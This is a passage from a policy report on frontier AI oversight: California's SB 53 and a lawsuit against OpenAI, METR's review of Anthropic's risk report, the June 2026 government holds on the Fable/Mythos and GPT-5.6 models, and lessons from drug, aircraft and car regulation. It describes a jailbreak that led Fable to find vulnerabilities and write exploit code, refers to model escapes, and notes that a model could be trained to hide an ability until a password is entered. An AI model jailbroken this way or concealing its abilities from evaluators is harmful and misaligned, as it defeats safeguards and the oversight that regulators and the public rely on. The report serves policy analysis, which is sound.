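Even so, much of the complaint is about attestation. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, so the state might have to connect OpenAI's assurances to a disaster on that scale. The older statute does not require this. The nuisance claim also lets the state ask a court to order changes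 in how OpenAI develops its models, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. These differences may explain Bonta's choice, though he could also have concluded that OpenAI had not broken SB 53.

No court has ruled on the allegations, but the complaint gives some idea of how hard it is to investigate a developer. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. An attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, during which the company's researchers will move on to newer models.

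Employees could help investigators, but they take a risk if they speak to people outside the channels the law protects. Duball recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them reported having been the company's contact for two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. SB 53 protects employees who go to the authorities or raise a concern inside the company, but it probably doesn't cover conversations with private evaluators.

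### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether outsiders can check a developer's statements comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report under its voluntary policy. One section considered whether AI could speed up AI research until people lost control of it. METR reviewed that section and did its own study of how much faster Anthropic's research had become.

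*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and did not ask to. METR also read the private version of the risk report, so it could compare that with the public version.

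The public and private versions differed in emphasis. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

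In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, though they were very uncertain about that share. If these estimates are right, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Anthropic's public statement may well have been literally true, then, and the criticism is that it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

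The difference matters for Anthropic's own rules because its policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and said the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it was not admitting that the August report was wrong.

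Readers cannot check most of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. Anthropic's reason is serious, because if publishing the evidence would speed up a dangerous race, the public is better off without it. But an official bound to secrecy could read the evidence without that danger, and SB 53 does not require anyone to show it to such an official.

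The review was also slow, appearing 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. If Anthropic really was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made as much progress in that time as it once made in more than seven months.

Earlier reviews had found problems. In May, METR (2026) examined the same section of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that the report established this. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review in October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted that review or vetoed its publication, but did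 neither.

Anthropic invited all of this scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, could also have demanded an external review of the August report but had not. Under SB 53, a developer that dislikes the results of one review can decline the next, but it must report what role outside evaluators played, even if they played none.

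Even a very honest company can give false assurances. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of that report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological requests. Its staff could have sincerely attested during those months that the filter was working, because only testing it would have revealed the error. The good-faith exemption would probably have protected them if they had made reasonable checks.

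Even expert testers may be unable to check a model's safeguards fully before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI was free to release it anyway, and the public had to take the company's word for the last set of changes.

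### Have the leading developers weakened their commitments?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, claims more broadly in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years. The article does not list the individual changes. The companies' documents support much of the claim, though the changes were of different kinds.

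Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or release more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The third version, from February 2026, dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers continued, and that some protections make sense only if the whole industry adopts them. The same revision opened the company to more scrutiny by introducing the regular risk reports that METR later criticised. Anthropic has continued to adjust the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the rules on redaction and review.

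When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and planned to handle it through its usage rules instead. The revision also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Manipulation returned as a category in the 2026 framework, but OpenAI has not yet published a tier for it. Constantin reports that the company is now rewriting its safety rules again because of the escapes, so the next change may tighten them.

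Google DeepMind's case is closer to a workaround. In its February 2025 framework, the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, without the usual safety documentation. It published a short model card several weeks afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

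ARI is therefore right that no outside standard prevented any of these changes, and all three companies cited competition or the behaviour of others as a reason for at least one of them. It is less clear that each change left the public worse off, because a company that could never relax a rule would be slow to adopt an experimental one. Even if the frameworks had been binding, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to revise them as they did, provided the companies published and justified the revisions. The law might have had more effect on Google, because a large developer must now publish its transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available, whatever it calls the release.

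### Choices for California's officials

The November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues focuses on how to run the law rather than how to replace it. Its contributors have unusual expertise, but some now work for companies the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group behind SB 53, has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

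The report identifies three early choices for California: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The Hugging Face dispute makes its call for fuller incident reporting more urgent, because better sorting will not help if companies do not have to report the most informative incidents. Officials can publish guidance on how they read the deception clause, but removing the injury requirement elsewhere in the definition would take a new law, such as Bauer-Kahan's bill.

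They have more room on the detail of frameworks. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, but it requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic, and the Attorney General could argue that an empty description does not count. A successful case would help companies that make specific promises, because being vague would no longer make their competitors safer from a lawsuit.

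## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government kept most customers from using new Anthropic and OpenAI models for two to three weeks, although no law required either company to get approval before a release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stopped Anthropic with an export-control order, while OpenAI held back at the White House's request. The government did not publish the safety standard it applied in either case.

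### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had considered something closer to licensing. Castro's May article, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, recounts that the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June.

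The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for testing models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Because the tests would measure only hacking ability, a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

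The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later described this as a bar on licensing, but it only prevents agencies from using that section as their authority to require a licence. The order also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A department could still use a licensing power it found in an older statute, and one did so ten days later.

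### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work, while Fable was for the general public and had much stronger ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US and UK governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

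Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House.

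Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could use either model, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

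Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter was poorly suited to this case. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order would have applied equally to a schoolteacher in Canada.

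It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign company can train a rival model on enough of those answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible, because the rules also cover information needed to develop controlled items such as hacking tools, and some of Fable's answers might qualify. But he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

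The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. After examining the Amazon report, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but officials published no results that contradicted them.

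Much depends on what makes a jailbreak serious. If any way past a safeguard is unacceptable, probably no advanced model could stay on sale, because Anthropic suspects no developer can prevent them all. If a jailbreak is serious only when it gives an attacker something new, Amazon's discovery was minor on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could learn the technique. In June, the company and the government had no such agreed scale.

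Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed the company to offer Mythos to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. He did not say whether the filter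 or the promises had changed that evaluation.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The department's secretary had found the safeguards insufficient, but Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

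### The request to OpenAI

Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners while officials worked on the new testing scheme, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

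OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol with about 20 organisations on 26 June. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It also reports that the model was below the "critical" cyber rating in the company's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI said it restricted access because of the government's request, not its own safety rules.

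No official publicly cited a law. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Washington cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but it is not clear what they were.

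When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted". The official was probably right about the law. OpenAI had received only a request, which it was free to ignore, while Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from proceeding without an answer. But if OpenAI had ignored the request, it would have risked getting a letter too. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June order.

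| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary involved |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | None cited |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Evidence | Amazon's jailbreak report, though the letter did not mention it | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
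| Access during the hold | Nobody at first; about 100 organisations could use Mythos from 26 June | About 20 approved organisations |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days from preview to public release |
| Known changes | A new filter and promises of closer cooperation | "Many changes", not specified |

### A licence without a licensing process

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the June events "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that such a system may be worse than an open one. ARI, which wants much stronger regulation than Cato does, also describes the events as a de facto licensing scheme. Cato does not want an FDA for AI, but it argues that a formal regulator has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic, it says, instead had to negotiate in private over a claim the public learned about from the press.

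The record supports Cato on most of this. Lutnick's letter gave no technical reason, his department acted without other departments' agreement, and developers could not tell from the 30 June announcement how to avoid the same treatment. It is less clear that Cato has identified the right threat. It concludes that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the supposedly voluntary tests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and this did not protect it. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, notes that Amazon's warning reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations.

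Cato's comparison also leaves out speed. Castro writes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. Many developers would prefer 13 unexplained days to a year of careful procedure. An official needs to be able to act within hours if a model on the market is helping attackers. But the government could have acted that fast without keeping its reasons secret. A statute could allow an emergency order and require the department to explain it and hold a hearing soon afterwards.

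Politics can also influence a formal process; Cato itself says the FDA could delay drugs for political reasons. Published explanations and appeals would at least make such delays easier to expose.

### Did the delays make anyone safer?

Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, before either hold took place. He predicted that pre-approval would slow developers, let politics influence technical decisions, and do little about foreign models.

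The delays were short compared with the months it takes to develop a model, but they still caused harm, particularly to customers who had started using Fable and lost it without warning. By the end of June, even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to leading models would undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

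Castro seems to have been right to worry about politics. In May he cited the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and warned that such a dispute would go very differently if the government could hold up a company's commercial releases. Within weeks the government had done this to Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated. However, the administration also held back OpenAI, which makes it less likely that it acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. OpenAI received a request instead of an order, but this may not have been favoritism, since OpenAI had been talking to officials throughout and its model was not yet public.

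There is little evidence that either hold improved safety. The Amazon technique now rarely works on Fable, but if Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, an attacker could have switched to that Chinese model. This supports Castro's point about foreign competitors. His point applies less well to Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Keeping Mythos from attackers would deny them a capability they could not get elsewhere, at least until a rival caught up. OpenAI's changes might have been more valuable than Anthropic's filter, but outsiders have not seen them and so cannot judge.

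Castro proposed a better-funded CAISI that tests models in partnership with companies. Anthropic already had such a partnership with the government, and it did not prevent the order. Castro had recognised the difficulty, writing that the more important question was what happens after officials gain access to a model.

### Would mandatory vetting have worked better?

Sexton argues that the events show the need for a law. Under his proposal, every frontier model would need an independent evaluation before release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. The evaluations would be as transparent as practicable, and any decision would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the evaluations. He says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to test models systematically, and wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

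His concern about unequal treatment is well supported. He asks whether the administration would have issued a similar order over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. A published standard would have forced officials to treat the two models alike or explain why they didn't.

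But Fable would probably have passed an evaluation before release. Its testers had not found a jailbreak that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities, and the government learned of Amazon's report only after the launch. Officials would still have needed a rule for what to do next. The case therefore most directly supports a published procedure for stopping a model already on sale, which some bills in Congress would create. Sexton accepts that oversight must continue after release and concedes that a White House could interfere with an agency that had the power to approve models.

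GPT-5.6 fits his proposal better. CAISI and other officials examined the model before its general release, and the delay lasted only two weeks. That suggests a government review need not take years. But it is not known how thorough the tests were, or whether a bad result would have kept the model off the market.

Anthropic also called for a law, writing in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In 2024 it had opposed letting California penalise developers before harm occurred.

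The June holds are good evidence of what happens when officials can stop a model without published rules, but weaker evidence of how a statutory approval process would work, since a statute could provide fixed criteria, deadlines, trained examiners and a right of appeal. Both cases concerned hacking, both companies cooperated, and the same administration handled them within a month. Outsiders do not know whether either model was too dangerous to release, so they cannot tell whether the government made the right decision, let alone how often a better-equipped regulator would.

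### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

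The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

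This could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires an audit. But the companies are due to hire them a month before the internal standards have to be in place, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so they could spend much of 2027 working out what to check.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Falsely announcing that it had hired an auditor would be riskier for a company, because that could break state laws against misleading statements, including SB 53 if the statement concerned how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could also threaten another export-control letter, but it would have to justify the letter by the danger of exporting a model, since missing a voluntary deadline is not an export violation. Open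 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

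## What have medicines, aircraft and cars shown about the two mechanisms?

Older industries have used approval and attestation for decades under published rules, which the June 2026 holds lacked. Governments approve medicines and aircraft designs before sale. American carmakers certify the safety of their own cars, and since 2002 chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts. Both mechanisms have sometimes failed badly, often because the people responsible for a check relied on information the company controlled.

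### Medicines

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but *Certified Safe* recounts that nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until patients had died. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people before Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors could retrieve the rest. A year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

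Under that law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this weak rule to keep thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the FDA's deadline each time. The drug caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad but only 17 in the United States, where the manufacturer had already given it to doctors for supposed trials that Kelsey could not block.

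Under the modern system, the FDA can require trials as well as refuse approval, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that these two powers strengthen each other. A company runs the trials the regulator wants because it cannot sell the drug without them, and most of the cost comes from those trials, not from the agency's decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will soon need again.

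That leverage weakens once a company has approval. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

An approval agency can make two mistakes: it can approve a harmful product, or it can keep a good one from people who need it. Suppose a new drug has a probability *p* of being dangerous, in which case it would kill *H* people before anyone withdrew it. If it is safe, it would save *b* lives a month. Another trial would take *t* months and have a chance *d* of revealing the danger. Ignoring false alarms, the trial saves lives on average if

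p × d × H > (1 − p) × b × t

The case for requiring a trial before release depends heavily on how reliably the trial catches danger. Suppose a product has a 2% chance of being dangerous and killing 10,000 people, and would otherwise save 20 lives a month. A six-month trial that would catch the danger 80% of the time prevents 160 deaths on average, while the delay causes about 118. If the trial would catch the danger only half the time, it prevents 100 deaths, fewer than the delay causes.

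In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure the harm from both delaying good drugs and approving unsafe ones. They studied a 1992 law that let the FDA collect fees from companies to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while any additional unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. The law shortened the review but kept the trials, so this finding supports staffing an approval agency properly, not abolishing it. However, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons, though FDA staff disputed some of the data.

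### Why drug approval fits frontier AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the drug approval system would work for frontier models. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. But a model changes when someone trains it further or builds new software around it. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and test results for one version might not apply to the next. The company that offers a model to the public may also not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it well.

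The harms of frontier AI are also much less certain than those of drugs. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they can use trial data to estimate how often it will occur. Experts can list some possible disasters from frontier AI but cannot estimate their probability, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

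Nobody knows the formula's *p* or *d* for a frontier model. *H* could be so large that even a poor test would justify a delay, but a regulator could use that reasoning to delay every model indefinitely. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest possible rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world.

An AI model can also be dangerous before a regulator approves it. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone if it is never sold, but thieves can copy a trained model and use it. Even requiring approval before training would not stop developers in other countries from building a similar model.

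Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it, and the expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and using them to learn which risks to test for. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century, beginning in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale. Weaker rules abroad did not lower drug standards, and European regulators eventually moved towards the stricter American approach.

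The weakness in this plan, as they acknowledge, is that the first severe AI disaster may be hard to recover from. Medical researchers also learned partly by checking their predictions. Regulators now approve many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, and researchers can find out later whether the patients lived longer. An AI model's low score on a test of biological knowledge is a similar proxy for safety, but researchers have little to check it against without real attacks.

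### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design. It first agrees with the manufacturer on a list of requirements, called the certification basis. Many are exact. For example, a twin-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway on take-off. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. The manufacturer then runs the tests, and the FAA checks that the results meet every requirement.

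The FAA delegates some of this checking to selected employees of the manufacturer, known as authorized representatives, who act on its behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing. This included the plans covering MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

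MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle sensors at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both flights crashed, killing 346 people in total. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating how the FAA came to approve the plane.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The law did not require Boeing to share the test result.

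In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with them. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes.

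The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The government had approved the plane, but for MCAS, the system that mattered most, it had relied on what Boeing chose to tell it. This can be worse than open attestation, because airlines and passengers reasonably believed that an independent official had checked.

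Delegation explains only part of the failure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure. But the House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, so hiring more experts would not have been enough.

The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground aircraft. After the first crash, it projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, following China, the EU and Canada. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator trials of pilots' reactions even during the tests for returning the MAX to service. The watchdog's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024)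 found that the agency's checks on Boeing's factories were also ineffective.

Even so, American commercial aviation has an excellent safety record. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control contributed to that record along with certification, but the MAX was an exception in a system that usually works.

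### Staged certification for AI

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's method to frontier models in five phases, and each phase before release ends with a gate. To get permission to train, the developer must forecast the model's abilities at several points during training, with a margin of error for each forecast. The developer then tests saved copies of the model from those points. If a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause.

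Writing the certification basis during training saves time later. The regulator has full access to the model and verifies the developer's experiments by repeating a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which ones. This would reduce the dependence on the applicant that undermined the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The final certificate specifies where and how the developer may offer the model, and inspections continue after release.

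The plan rates its own difficulties as "shallow", "deep" or "blurry" (too uncertain to judge). It rates secret training as shallow because of the computing power involved. The deep problems include writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. Those two tasks are central to aircraft certification, so the plan borrows the FAA's procedure without yet having the engineering knowledge that makes it useful. The FAA can limit the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

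A developer could also cheat by certifying one model and releasing another, or by training a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* argues that few would take the risk, because a developer needs a new approval every year or two and would fall behind if the regulator stopped trusting it. Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs much less often, which may help explain Boeing's behaviour.

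### Cars

American car safety works by attestation. Under a 1966 law, the government writes the standards, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet them, and sales can begin without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a car violates a standard or has a dangerous defect, the manufacturer must recall and repair it free of charge.

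Europe uses type approval for cars. A national authority has to approve each new model before it goes on sale, usually after a testing company paid by the manufacturer has examined sample vehicles. The approval then holds throughout the EU.

There is little evidence that either method produces safer cars. In a study funded by carmakers, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Flannagan and colleagues (2015) found that European models protected people better in front and side collisions and American models in rollovers. The difference probably comes more from what the two sets of standards require than from who certifies the cars. In both the EU and the US, a public authority decides what counts as safe enough for cars, which is not the case under the state AI laws.

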